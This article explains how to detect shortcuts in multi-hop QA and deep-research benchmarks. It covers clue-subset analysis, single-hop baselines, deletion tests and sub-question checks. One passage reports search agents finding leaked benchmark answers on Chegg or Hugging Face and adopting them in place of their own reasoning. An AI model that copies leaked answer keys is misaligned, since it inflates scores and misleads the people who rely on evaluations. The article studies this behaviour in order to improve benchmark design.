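# Detecting shortcuts in multi-hop benchmarks for AI agents

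## What a multi-hop benchmark claims and what counts as a shortcut

A multi-hop benchmark is a standard test of whether an AI system can answer a question or finish a task that takes several linked steps. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A solver has to work out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth. Each step from one fact or entity to the next is a hop. Yorke is the bridge entity, the unnamed person, place or thing that one hop must find before the next can begin.

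The main score on a multi-hop benchmark is usually the share of final answers that match a key, and people read a high score as a sign that the system can combine facts. But many items have a shortcut, which is a way to reach the accepted answer while skipping at least one hop the benchmark is meant to test. A correct answer earns the same mark whether it came from a shortcut or the full chain, so the score alone doesn't show which one the system used.

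### The parts of an item and the inference drawn from it

An item has four parts: the question or task, the evidence, the accepted answer, and the intended chain, which is the sequence of hops the authors had in mind. Some authors write the chain down. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) records it as triples of subject, relation and object. One of its questions asks who founded the company that distributed the film *La La Land*. The first triple leads from the film to Summit Entertainment, and the second from the company to Bernd Eichinger.

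The older benchmarks provide a fixed set of passages as evidence. HotpotQA's smaller setting provides ten passages, including the two that the question's writer worked from and eight distractors, which look relevant but do not support the answer. Benchmarks for agents often use the whole web as evidence.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, the model reasons over everything that has happened so far, takes an action such as sending a query to a search engine, reads the result, and repeats this until it answers. The record of this process is the agent's trajectory. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) had a fairly typical set of tools: one for searching, which returned up to ten results, one for reading a full page, and one for running Python code. They were limited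 to 250 steps. An auditor can read all ten passages in a bundle to check whether one of them reveals the answer, but nobody can check the whole web that way.

Multi-hop benchmarks rely on the inference that a model that answers correctly has composed the intended steps. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) shows with simple arithmetic how badly this inference can fail. Suppose a model performs any single hop correctly with probability p, and the hops are independent. It then completes a chain of k hops with probability at most pᵏ. Suppose it can also get the last hop right without the results of the earlier ones, with probability r, however long the chain is. With p at 0.9 and four hops, the full route works about 66% of the time, so a model with an r of 0.7 does better by skipping to the last hop. Adding hops makes an item look harder but also increases the advantage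 of skipping, unless the benchmark's designers keep r below pᵏ.

### A bridge question and a comparison question

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, examine a HotpotQA question that names a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat it protects. In the intended chain, the solver learns from the passage about the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then learns from the passage about bonobos that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees.

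But only one of the ten passages is about an animal, so a solver can ignore the reserve, go to the animal passage and copy out the old name. The question is worded as two hops but can be answered in one. Min and colleagues conclude that whether a question requires multi-hop reasoning depends on both the question and the evidence supplied with it. If the distractors included several other animals with discarded names, the same question would probably require both hops.

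Comparison questions have no bridge entity, because the solver looks up two things separately and then compares them. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK. The solver can answer this from the article on Iron Maiden alone. Asking whether the two bands are from the same country removes the shortcut, because the solver then needs both articles.

Other comparison questions need one lookup or two, depending on the facts. Min and colleagues cite a question about whether *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* are both magazines. If the first title a solver checks is not a magazine, the answer is no and the second lookup is unnecessary. Otherwise, the solver has to check the other title too.

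### What four standard benchmarks ask for

HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia passages. A solver must give the answer and identify the supporting sentences, using either ten passages or the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

Ho and colleagues generated the roughly 193,000 questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA from templates. Some are comparisons, and some are two-step chains such as the *La La Land* question. Others are about family relations, such as who Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather was, which is answered by way of his mother. The rest combine a chain with a comparison, such as whether the director of *La La Land* or the director of *Tenet* was born first.

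MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. Trivedi and colleagues built them by joining single-hop questions and filtering out pairs in which the second question did not depend on the first. For example, to say what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died, a solver finds that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound.

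BrowseComp is meant to test sustained browsing, and it doesn't supply a set of passages. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human writers designed its 1,266 questions to be hard to solve but to have short answers that are easy to verify. An agent typically has to identify something from many clues.

### Where the shortcut gets its answer

It helps to sort shortcuts by the source of the answer, because a check that catches one source can miss another.

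The most obvious shortcut is answering from memory. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a question that leads from a coastal town to a Roman conqueror, a river he crossed in defiance of the republic, a naval battle, and finally a queen. The model proposed Cleopatra before it had searched for anything, and later ran a query that already contained her name. This can happen even if the benchmark hasn't leaked because, as *LiveBrowseComp* stresses, a model that knows enough about the world can answer questions it has never seen.

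Sometimes one passage is enough to answer the question. Another question from Deng and colleagues describes a Pacific holding company that traces its origins to a hospitality entrepreneur in Apia, Samoa. In the first round of searching, a single snippet gave the name, Grey Investment Group, and several of the facts about it. Deng and colleagues also prove a general version of this point for an idealized solver that has no prior knowledge and never guesses. An identifying subset is a set of clues that is enough by itself to single out the answer. If one query that the solver can write from the start returns the evidence for such a subset, the solver needs only one search, no matter how many facts went into the question.

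A solver can also find every relevant passage without connecting them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, call this disconnected reasoning. Their example asks which country gained independence in the year the cold war started. A model picks out the only passage that mentions the cold war and, separately, the only passage that mentions a country's independence with a date, then answers India. The answer and both passages are right, but the model did not use the year in the first passage, 1947, to choose the second. A grader who checks only whether the model found the supporting facts will pass it.

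Unannotated evidence can also create a shortcut. One question in 2WikiMultiHopQA is about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter, and the chain runs through the 6th Earl to the 5th. If a distractor passage happened to set out the whole family line, a solver could find the grandfather in one step. Ho and colleagues prevent this shortcut in the first passage by requiring that it mention the bridge entity and not contain the answer. That rule doesn't cover the other passages, and it can't limit what an agent finds on the open web.

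Unlike a sufficient passage, surface cues let a solver guess the correct answer without any proof. The bonobo passage doesn't state which animal the reserve protects, but a solver can guess correctly because the answer must be an animal and only one is mentioned. Trivedi and colleagues describe the same weakness in a HotpotQA question about the satirical novel that made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. The passages mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a solver can find the title without learning that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. The question's wording can also be a cue, for instance when it repeats a distinctive quotation that an agent can search for.

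Leaked answers are the last source. Wang and colleagues show an agent partway through a medical exam question when it opens a page on Chegg, a study-help site, that has the answer. The agent drops its line of reasoning and adopts what the page says. They grade leakage by severity:

- The search results contain links to the benchmark or to sites that host it.
- A page shows the question's text, or the source behind it, without the answer.
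- A page shows the question and the answer together.

Only the third gives the agent the answer directly. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) had already reported that agents found question-and-answer pairs on Hugging Face, a site where researchers publish datasets, and often acknowledged this in their reasoning.

These kinds of shortcut overlap, and an auditor need not spend long deciding which label fits best. For example, an agent can answer the Cleopatra question from memory, and it may well be able to answer it from a lucky search result too.

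### A shortcut or just another route

A solver can leave the intended chain without taking a shortcut. In the cold war example, a solver could start from the year and look for a country, or start from a country's date of independence and check it against the cold war. Trivedi and colleagues count both as connected reasoning because one fact guides the choice of the other. The second is an alternative route, which is a valid way to reach the answer that differs from the intended chain but still uses the claimed ability.

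Skipping a step is a shortcut if the step is part of the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Suppose an agent gets the question about the Earl of Exeter's grandfather and goes straight to a family tree. That trajectory is good searching if the benchmark claims to test whether agents can find facts on the web, but it is a shortcut if the benchmark claims to test whether they can combine two separate facts, because the agent has skipped combining them.

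Agents that operate websites raise the same issue. *LiveBrowseComp* cites earlier work on the Online-Mind2Web evaluation, which found web agents using outside search engines to bypass the intended interaction with the site. The agents did nothing wrong, and a user who wanted the information would welcome the efficiency, but their scores no longer support the claim that they can navigate an unfamiliar site. The benchmark's designers have to either narrow that claim or change the task.

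Guessing an answer from memory and then confirming it by search is harder to classify. The confirmation is real work, and for many users' purposes, it would be good practice. But if a benchmark claims to measure whether agents can discover what they do not already know, this seems to be a shortcut because the agent skips the discovery. Copying a leaked answer key seems to be a shortcut whatever the benchmark claims to measure.

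Deciding what counts as a shortcut requires a clear statement of the benchmark's claim. If the claim is vague, two careful auditors can disagree about whether the same trajectory contains a shortcut.

### Needed by the documents or needed by the model

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which an item can "require" a hop. Both involve removing the evidence for that hop from the full set of documents. The hop is logically necessary (the paper's term is "conceptually") if the remaining documents contain no sufficient path to the answer. It is behaviorally necessary for a particular model if that model answers correctly with the full set and wrongly with the reduced one.

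Whether a hop is logically necessary depends only on the documents, so a patient reader could establish it without running a model. Whether it is behaviorally necessary depends on the model and the item being tested. In the *La La Land* question, one passage names Summit Entertainment as the distributor. If the remaining documents don't link the film to Eichinger once that passage is removed, the hop is logically necessary. It is not behaviorally necessary for a model that remembers who distributed the film, because that model will answer correctly without the passage.

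The reverse mismatch can also occur when two passages each supply the same fact. Neither passage is logically necessary, but a weak model may fail without the one it would have used.

A claim about what a model did requires hops that are necessary in the behavioral sense, which a well-formed chain does not guarantee. Tao and colleagues measure this with the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), the average share of hops whose deletion makes the answer wrong, among items the model answered correctly with full evidence. Averaged over three current models, BNR was between 17% and 27% on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They note that BNR records whether a correct answer survives a deletion, not whether the model used the hop internally. BNR also depends on the models tested, because newer models absorb more facts and can stop needing a hop that earlier models needed to answer the same item.

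### The order of checks

An auditor does best to start with what needs no model at all and to leave the slow reading for last.

1. Write down the claimed ability and the intended chain, and decide in advance which departures will count as alternative routes.
2. Read the question and its clues, looking for an identifying subset that makes the other clues redundant.
3. Run a single-hop baseline, a solver that sees only one passage or one step's evidence at a time. If it succeeds, the item does not force anyone to combine evidence.
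4. Delete the evidence for one hop, leave everything else alone, and ask again. Alongside this, run a matched control that deletes a similar amount of irrelevant text, in case the deletion itself does the damage. A variant, counterfactual substitution, replaces the fact with a different one to see whether the answer changes accordingly.
5. Find out why some answers survived. A closed-book test, with all documents and tools removed, shows whether memory can supply the answer, and a search of the pages the agent retrieved shows whether the answer had leaked.
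6. Read the trajectory. Two agents with the same answer and the same number of searches may differ in whether the answer first turned up on a page or in the model's own reasoning, and only the record of the run shows which.

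## Auditing the question and its clues

An auditor can find many shortcuts by reading the question before scoring any agent on it. They look for the smallest subset of clues that identifies the answer, then work out how easily a solver could find the evidence for those clues.

### Clues as constraints

Deng and colleagues make this precise in FORT, their method for generating search questions that resist shortcuts. They describe a question q by a set of candidates X, a set of clues C, and a search tool Σ. The candidates might be every bridge in a country or every year in a century. Each clue c is a yes-or-no test, with c(x) = 1 if candidate x satisfies it. The search tool matters because one search engine may immediately find a fact that another misses.

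For any subset P of the clues C, Ans(P) is the set of candidates that satisfy every clue in P. The full question should have a single answer, y\*, so Ans(C) = {y\*}. P is an identifying subset if Ans(P) = {y\*} too. Adding a clue can never enlarge Ans(P), so the auditor doesn't always have to check every subset. If a question has n clues and none of the n subsets that leave out exactly one clue is identifying, no smaller subset is either.

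To get from clues to search effort, Deng and colleagues use their idealized solver, which has no prior knowledge and answers only with evidence for an identifying subset. It can use a name or number in a query only if the question or an earlier result supplied it. D(q) is the lowest average number of searches that such a solver could need in the runs where it succeeds. Three more quantities belong to a particular identifying subset P:

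- Q(P) is the fewest searches that gather the evidence for P, given that the solver must obtain each name before it can search for it.
- M(P) is the fewest searches that would gather the same evidence if the solver could use any name from the start.
- dep(P) is the length of the longest run of searches in which each one needs something the one before it revealed, measured on the route that keeps this run shortest.

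Q\* is the smallest Q(P) among all the identifying subsets. The main result is a lower bound on the cost of searching:

D(q) ≥ Q\* ≥ min max{M(P), dep(P)}, with the minimum taken over identifying subsets P.

This holds because any successful run gathers evidence for some identifying subset using queries the solver was able to write, so it is one of the routes that Q\* covers and cannot be shorter than the shortest of them. A route also cannot be shorter than M(P), which drops a restriction, or than the longest chain of dependent searches it contains.

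The minimum covers every identifying subset, including those the question's author never noticed. The bound does not depend on the size of the graph used to build the question. Even if the graph has twenty entities, Q\* is 1 when one opening query is enough.

### Four features that make a cheap route likely

A clue can be too selective. "Worked at a university in France" fits thousands of people, while "won Nobel Prizes in two scientific fields" fits only Marie Curie. Deng and colleagues describe a question that asks for a year in the middle of the twentieth century and offers four clues: a refugee convention, a UN agency, a martial arts contest in South America, and a US network's first regular colour broadcasts in late June. The agent searched using only the broadcasting clue and from then on treated 1951, the correct answer, as its main candidate. The question was already vulnerable to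 shortcuts because the middle of a century contains a few dozen years at most.

One page can confirm several clues at once, as a single snippet did for the Samoan holding company, and this lowers M(P). An author who takes four clues from one encyclopedia article has probably written a question that the same article answers.

A solver can search directly for names, numbers and distinctive phrases given in the question. These lower dep(P) because the solver no longer has to discover them. One question describes a Canadian union leader through his union's acronym, the origin of a city's name, the city's airport and a pickleball player who shares his name. It also says he remarked that people in the province want to work, not protest. The agent searched for that phrase along with the union and the city, and found Jack Munro in the results. It had to work out the city first, so it skipped only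 part of the intended chain.

The solver may also suspect the answer already, as it did with Cleopatra. This does not change Q\*, which describes a solver without memories, but it lets a real model do better than the bound. An auditor can't tell from the wording whether a solver already suspects the answer, but a famous answer is a warning sign, so FORT favours obscure subjects.

### A worked example and its repair

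Suppose a database lists 6,000 bridges, and a question asks for the one that fits four clues. The bridge opened in the 1930s, carries a tram line and has a main span of 187.4 metres. The founder of the firm that built it studied under the professor who taught the architect of a national library named in the question.

The last clue contains five hops, from the library to its architect, then to the professor, the firm's founder, the firm, and the bridge. For each clue, the table gives the number of bridges that fit it alone and the number that fit the other three together. The repaired version replaces the exact span with "between 150 and 250 metres".

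| Clue | Fit this clue alone | Left after deleting it, original | Left after deleting it, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's link to the library | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| Opened in the 1930s | 900 | 1 | 2 |
| Carries a tram line | 150 | 1 | 2 |
| Main span | 1 originally, 400 repaired | 2 | 2 |

In the original question, the span alone narrows 6,000 candidates to one. A solver can search for a bridge with a 187.4-metre span and read off the name, so Q\* is 1 and none of the five hops is necessary. After the repair, removing any clue leaves at least two bridges, so a solver needs all the clues to identify the answer. A solver that ignores the library is left with nine bridges.

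The repaired question still needs fewer than five searches. Suppose each search returns one page, and each page mentions everything its subject is directly linked to. The architect's page gives the library and the professor, the founder's page gives the professor and the firm, and the bridge's page gives the firm and the other three facts. These three pages hold all the evidence, and the solver can learn each name before needing to search for it, so Q\* is 3. This isn't a shortcut, because the solver uses every link, but it shows why the number of hops is a poor estimate of the number of searches needed.

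The repair is imperfect because a solver that skips the tram clue still has two bridges to choose from and will guess correctly half the time. Real models guess, unlike the imagined solver, so an auditor should prefer deletions that leave many candidates to deletions that leave two.

Broadening a clue can also make a second answer correct. Deng and colleagues had three annotators examine 50 questions before and after such repairs. The share with a unique answer fell from 96% to 92%, and the share with unambiguous wording fell from 98% to 92%. These drops of two and three questions are too small to show that repair does harm, but they are a reason to check uniqueness again after every edit.

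### Hints in the wording

Questions with the same answer can differ in how much they reveal about the steps needed to reach it. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) illustrates this with three questions about Graham Cornes, a former footballer.

One question asks for the husband of the stepmother of Kane Cornes's brother. It contains a path hint: the wording lays out the chain, so the solver only has to look up the brother, the stepmother and the husband in that order. The paper puts HotpotQA in this category. Another question asks for a former footballer who presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, who stood as a Labor candidate in 2007. Those facts are a specification hint. Together they identify the answer, as the clues in BrowseComp do, but they give the solver no starting point. The remaining question just asks who Kane Cornes's father is.

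The plain question has the same intended chain as the narrated one: Kane's brother is Chad, Chad's stepmother is Nicole, and Nicole's husband is Graham. But now the solver has to think of going through the brother and the stepmother, and see that these facts together point to the father. Following a stated path tests whether a solver can look up a relation and carry the result to the next step. Discovering a path also tests whether it can choose among the many links on a page without knowing which ones lead to the answer, and abandon the wrong ones. A model could be good at following paths and poor at discovering them, so a high score on narrated questions is only weak evidence that it can discover them.

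The plain question also requires a looser inference. If Kane and Chad were half-brothers, Nicole's husband might be the father of only one of them, so a solver that reaches the intended answer from family facts has made a good guess but hasn't proved it.

Neither kind of hint is a shortcut in itself. A solver may still need all three hops to answer the narrated question, and a benchmark presented only as a test of instruction following can reasonably use such questions. Specification hints need closer auditing because any one of the listed facts might be enough on its own to answer the question.

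Removing the hints from a question doesn't remove the shortcuts. Anyone with an ordinary search engine can treat "who is his father" as a one-hop question, because a page that mentions both men may well say how they are related. *Demystifying Deep Search* acknowledges this, and its benchmark, WebDetective, forces agents to take the longer route by hiding names in a closed copy of Wikipedia.

### Deleting one clue at a time

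An auditor of web questions will rarely have a database like the one that supplied the counts in the bridge example. *VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a workable substitute for questions about images. One of its tasks shows a work of art and asks for a city. The route runs through an art school named after the artist, an honour the school received, the country that awards it, and a group of countries named after the city, Weimar. The question adds that the group includes a Western European country, and an auditor would want to know whether this clue helps narrow down the answer.

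Their procedure relies on an evidence graph, a record of the entities behind a question and the sourced relations between them:

1. Match each clue to a link or condition in the graph.
2. Delete one clue and change nothing else, apart from minimal repairs to the grammar.
3. Have a program check whether the remaining conditions still lead to the answer and to no other.
4. Give the original and the shortened question to a solver that has the image, search tools and the same budget both times, but not the answer or the intended chain.

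A clue is redundant if, after it is deleted, the remaining conditions still determine the answer, another verified route exists, or the solver still finds the answer. To call a clue necessary, He and colleagues require that deleting it break the unique route in the graph and that the solver fail to find the answer. They use the solver's result only if it answered the original question correctly, because otherwise it could have failed on the shortened question for an unrelated reason. Human reviewers check the unclear cases.

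Among the draft questions that reached this check, 18.6% had a redundant clue. In a separate human review of drafts, 89.7% needed all of their annotated steps, and the main fault in the others was an intermediate entity that a solver could skip. He and colleagues also gave drafts to a solver that saw the text but not the image, and it found a shortcut in 27.1% of them. They later rewrote or discarded the faulty drafts, but a benchmark with similarly written questions and no such check could plausibly have faults at similar rates.

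An auditor has to repeat the procedure after each change. Suppose a question gives both the exact span of a bridge and its exact opening date, and either is enough to identify it. Deleting either clue leaves the answer fixed, so both look redundant, but removing both might leave a question with several answers. When He and colleagues shorten a question, they recompute the route and the number of steps, then rerun the check for text-only shortcuts.

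### Counting the hops that the wording expresses

A question's label can also give more hops than its wording contains. This happens easily when a program builds a long path through a knowledge graph and a language model turns that path into a question, because the model may drop a link while the label stays the same.

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) check for this in *HopRefusalBench*, a benchmark of 889 questions that are unanswerable by design. A language model goes through the hidden path link by link and quotes the words in the question that express each one. A hop counts only if those words would force a solver to take it. It isn't enough for the hop to appear in the hidden path or in the benchmark's explanation of why the question has no answer. If the path behind the bridge question continued to the town where the bridge stands, but the question asked only for the bridge, the model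 would count five hops and ignore the sixth. Xie and colleagues also leave the unanswerable step out of this count and add it back when they report the depth of the chain. When they checked 89 of the finished questions by hand, the hop label was exactly right in 85.

This audit catches only inflated labels. The original bridge question expresses all five of its hops, so it would pass, although a solver needs none of them. The audit also works poorly for questions without hints. "Who is Kane Cornes's father?" expresses one hop, however long the intended route is. The case for calling such a question multi-hop has to rest on the documents available to the solver rather than on the question's wording.

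### When a description helps the search engine

Question writers often add descriptive clues to make a question harder, but *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen et al., 2026) argues that this tends to backfire. Its example asks for a song by the Taiwanese singer Jay Chou that came out in 2003, is a ballad, lasts more than four minutes and features a piano. Search engines index these kinds of facts, so the solver can submit the whole description as a query and get back a short list, instead of listing Chou's songs and checking each one. In the paper's terms, a task meant to take a number of steps proportional to the number of candidates takes only one lookup. The paper concludes that such benchmarks measure skill at writing queries more than thoroughness in searching.

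They make a related complaint that hop count is a poor measure of difficulty. A question about the grandfather of the husband of the first woman to win a Nobel Prize has a long chain, but each step has roughly one possible result. A two-hop question can be much harder if the first hop leads to thousands of candidates.

Their alternative is a cryptographic hash, which is easy to check but useless as a search query. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters with no visible relation to the text's meaning. A task might ask which of an organisation's models on Hugging Face has a name that produces a given hash. Searching for the hash won't find the model, so the agent has to collect the names and test them. With one target among N items in random order, it will check (N + 1)/2 of them on average. Wu and colleagues report that the models they tested made 1.4 to 4.2 times as many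 tool calls on these tasks as on WideSearch, a benchmark about compiling long lists. That fits their argument, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the hashes may not account for the whole gap.

The argument holds for precise descriptions but goes too far if it covers all descriptions. FORT's questions consist of descriptive clues, but Deng and colleagues blur the exact values, for example by turning 1863 into the second half of the nineteenth century. When they generated 3,000 questions without the blurring and kept the other controls, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 78.8%, and the average successful run fell from about 92 searches to 73. So vague descriptions obstruct a search engine to some extent. Hash clues also have a drawback, because they test whether an agent can work through a long list. An agent can do that perfectly without ever using one fact to find another, which is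 the ability that multi-hop benchmarks are supposed to measure.

### What the audit cannot settle

Showing that a question has only one answer is much harder than showing that a subset of its clues fits several answers. An auditor can prove that three clues do not identify the bridge by finding one other bridge that fits them, but proving that all four clues do identify it requires ruling out every other bridge in the world. Deng and colleagues say that exact candidate counts are not available on the open web, and they ask a language model to judge whether a clue looks too distinctive while they build questions.

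Human checking helps, but it can also miss answers. Wu and colleagues asked whether a virtual singer called KAF had ever hosted a radio show, and if so, which show had the most episodes. One annotator found no show, another found a short series, and a more systematic search later found several longer ones. Annotators who miss the same evidence can agree on a wrong answer. In Deng and colleagues' audit, annotators judged the answer unique for 94% of the questions that had needed no repair because they found no plausible rival, but one may still exist.

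A question can have a short route that no solver finds. Q\* is the length of the best route for someone who knows which clue to use and how to phrase the query. Even D(q) counts only successful runs, so a solver that finds the one-query route once in a thousand attempts and gives up otherwise would still be counted as needing one query. An agent might spend fifty searches on the original bridge question because it began with the library and never tried the span. The question would still have a shortcut, and another agent, or the same agent on another run, might take it.

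## Giving the solver only one hop's evidence

A single-hop baseline shows whether a solver can find a shortcut in practice. The solver sees one passage at a time, so it cannot use a fact from one passage to interpret another. The auditor counts how many questions it still answers correctly.

### Building the baseline

Suppose a question comes with ten passages. The auditor gives the solver the question with one passage at a time. For each passage, the solver returns an answer and a score for how likely the passage is to contain no answer. The baseline's final answer is the one from the passage with the lowest score.

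In 2019, Min and colleagues built such a baseline for HotpotQA by training BERT, an early language model, on the task. The baseline could not combine passages, yet it scored 67.08 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the accepted one. The best published system in their comparison scored only slightly higher, at 69.76.

The fairest comparison is with the same model reading all ten passages at once. Otherwise, the gap in scores reflects differences between models as well as the missing evidence. Min and colleagues compared their baseline with other teams' systems, so their gap of under three points is only a rough estimate of the missing evidence's effect.

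An auditor must also calculate what guessing would score. Suppose a baseline gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right and guesses at random whenever it finds no shortcut. It probably found shortcuts in about 47 questions and guessed right on 13 of the other 53. On HotpotQA's comparison questions that need both facts, the BERT baseline scored 54.46 F1, which is close to chance because most of these questions have only two possible answers. It scored 70.54 on the comparison questions that need only one fact.

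### Why one passage was often enough

Min and colleagues also tested people under this restriction. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions, some with all ten passages and others without the passage for the first hop. They scored 87.37 F1 with all ten passages and 82.06 without the first-hop passage, so removing half of the intended evidence lowered the score by about five points.

To find out why, they sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

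| Finding | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both hops | 27% | Which city is home to the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? The passages describe several universities. |
| Weak distractors | 35% | What government position did the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? Only one actress in the passages held one. |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? The company had only one founder. |
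| One hop from the outset | 8% | When did Poison release a particular album? |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Better distractors could fix the questions in the second row but not the Kaiser question, because the company's name identifies the founder whatever else is in the bundle.

The baseline often needed very little of the question. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, the baseline's score fell only to 52.13. The *Kiss and Tell* question becomes "What government position was held", which omits the film but still shows what kind of answer to look for.

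### Taking away more of the input

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, applied the same idea to single sentences. Their model scored each sentence separately, and its choice counted as correct if the sentence contained the answer. It chose correctly on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a sentence picked at random. On WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset that also links facts across documents, the figures were 66.1% and 6.5%.

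One HotpotQA question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended chain runs from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi. But the sentence containing the answer says that the Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, which repeats so much of the question that a solver can find it by matching words, without linking the family to the group. The percentages are somewhat inflated, since pointing to a sentence is easier than extracting the answer, and one sentence can contain several plausible answers.

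Chen and Durrett then gave a model only the question and the answer options, without the passages. This no-passage baseline scored 59.70% on WikiHop, while three published systems that read the passages scored between 56.00% and 64.80%. The type of an option sometimes revealed the answer. In a question about a man's employer, for example, only one option was an organisation. They also turned HotpotQA into a ten-option test, using random entities from the passages as wrong options. The no-passage baseline scored 68.01%, and two models that read the passages scored 68.75% and 70.01%. Reading the passages added at most two points, so this version of HotpotQA is a poor test of whether a model can combine evidence.

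A question-only baseline also tests what today's models have memorized, so success doesn't by itself point to a flaw in the wording. Choices-only baselines, which show only the answer options, need similar care. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 language models this way on three single-question benchmarks. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test where most questions have four options.

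Some of the successes relied on shallow shortcuts. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, one model picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. The hidden question was which item could demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and replacing the engine with a gas stove removed the shortcut. In other cases, the model guessed the question in its written reasoning and then answered it. On ARC, those guesses matched the real question in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures.

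Balepur and colleagues conclude that a model's success from the answer choices alone is not always a flaw, because reconstructing the question can take real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, accounts for this by having the model guess the missing question as well as the answer. A judge then decides whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one. Reconstruction is a weaker defence of success from the choices alone on a multi-hop benchmark, because the reconstructed question may be a one-hop question with the same answer.

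### Testing questions while a program writes them

The single-hop baseline now also serves as a training signal. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write practice questions for search agents. The model receives a chain of linked entities with a passage about each, and earns a reward only if the full set of passages supports the answer better than any shortcut does.

Let q be the question, A the accepted answer and c the evidence supplied. A second model computes ℓ(A | q, c), the average log-probability it gives to each token, or piece of text, in A. The gain is

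g = ℓ(A | q, all passages) − max ℓ(A | q, b), with the maximum taken over shortcut contexts b.

There are four kinds of shortcut context: no evidence, the starting entity's passage alone (source-only), the results of a single search using the question as the query, and each hop's passage alone (per-hop). A question gets no credit for its evidence if its gain is negative, which means that some shortcut context makes the answer more likely than the full chain does.

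Two cases show why the comparison needs several contexts. For a question leading from Lake Ontario to the Saint Lawrence, Qian and colleagues measured a gain of +1.422 without the source-only context and −0.953 with it, because the starting passage was enough on its own. For a question leading from Hypatima to the Macquarie River, the gain was +9.754 without the per-hop contexts and −0.117 with them, because one passage supported the answer about as well as all of them together. No other context in the comparison came close, so an auditor who had tested only the starting passage and a single search would have rated this question as excellent.

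Qian and colleagues then audited 100 questions from their method, Dr. Free, and 100 from Dr. Zero, an earlier method that rewards questions for being difficult. Without seeing the accepted answers, the judge, GPT-4o, could answer 81% of the Dr. Zero questions from the starting passage and 88% from some single passage, compared with 3% and 5% for Dr. Free. One Dr. Zero question was labelled four-hop but asked only which beach a battalion landed on, which the starting passage stated. Rewarding difficulty evidently did not ensure that questions needed evidence from several hops. The audit favours Dr. Free because it tests for the same kinds of shortcut that Dr. Free's training penalised, and other kinds could remain.

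The per-hop test also gives the solver the right passage instead of making it find one. Given only an article about Thom Yorke, a solver can say when Radiohead's singer was born, but an agent with a search engine may have to learn his name before it can find the article. Per-hop success therefore shows only that the passage is sufficient once found. For a benchmark on the open web, the single-search context better shows whether an agent can reach the answer without the first hop. It flagged 65% of Dr. Zero's questions and 2% of Dr. Free's.

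### Asking each hop as its own question

Another check is to leave the evidence unchanged and ask about each hop separately. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split each of 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two single-hop sub-questions. One original question was in what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. A system correctly answered 1999, but when asked for the film, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

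Tang and colleagues tested three systems and found that, among the questions each system answered correctly, it got at least one part wrong in between 49.8% and 60.4%. These figures overstate how often the systems skipped a hop, because they are based on exact matches with the accepted wording. Under a looser matching rule that the team also tried, the range falls to about 38% to 49%.

The second part also has the same answer as the whole question, so a system that gets the whole right and the second part wrong may have missed the second part only because it was reworded. A shortcut would produce a wrong first part with everything else right. This pattern still accounts for a large share of the correct answers, 30% to 34% under exact matching.

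Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, found the same pattern in two models that write free-form answers, one from memory and the other from supplied passages. When the models answered both parts of a question correctly, they answered the whole question correctly 85% and 88% of the time. When they answered only the second part correctly, they still answered the whole question correctly 46% and 75% of the time. For example, one model named the wrong team as the 2006 NFC champions in American football, but gave the right stadium when asked where the champions played.

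Models also sometimes answered both parts of a question correctly but got the whole question wrong. One model correctly answered that Corona Light comes from Mexico and that Felipe Calderón was Mexico's president in 2011, but named Juan Manuel Santos when asked for the president of the country that makes the beer. A wrong answer to one part doesn't always mean that the model skipped that hop. If the first part has several correct answers, a model that gives only one of them gets no credit, even though that one may be all it needs to answer the whole question.

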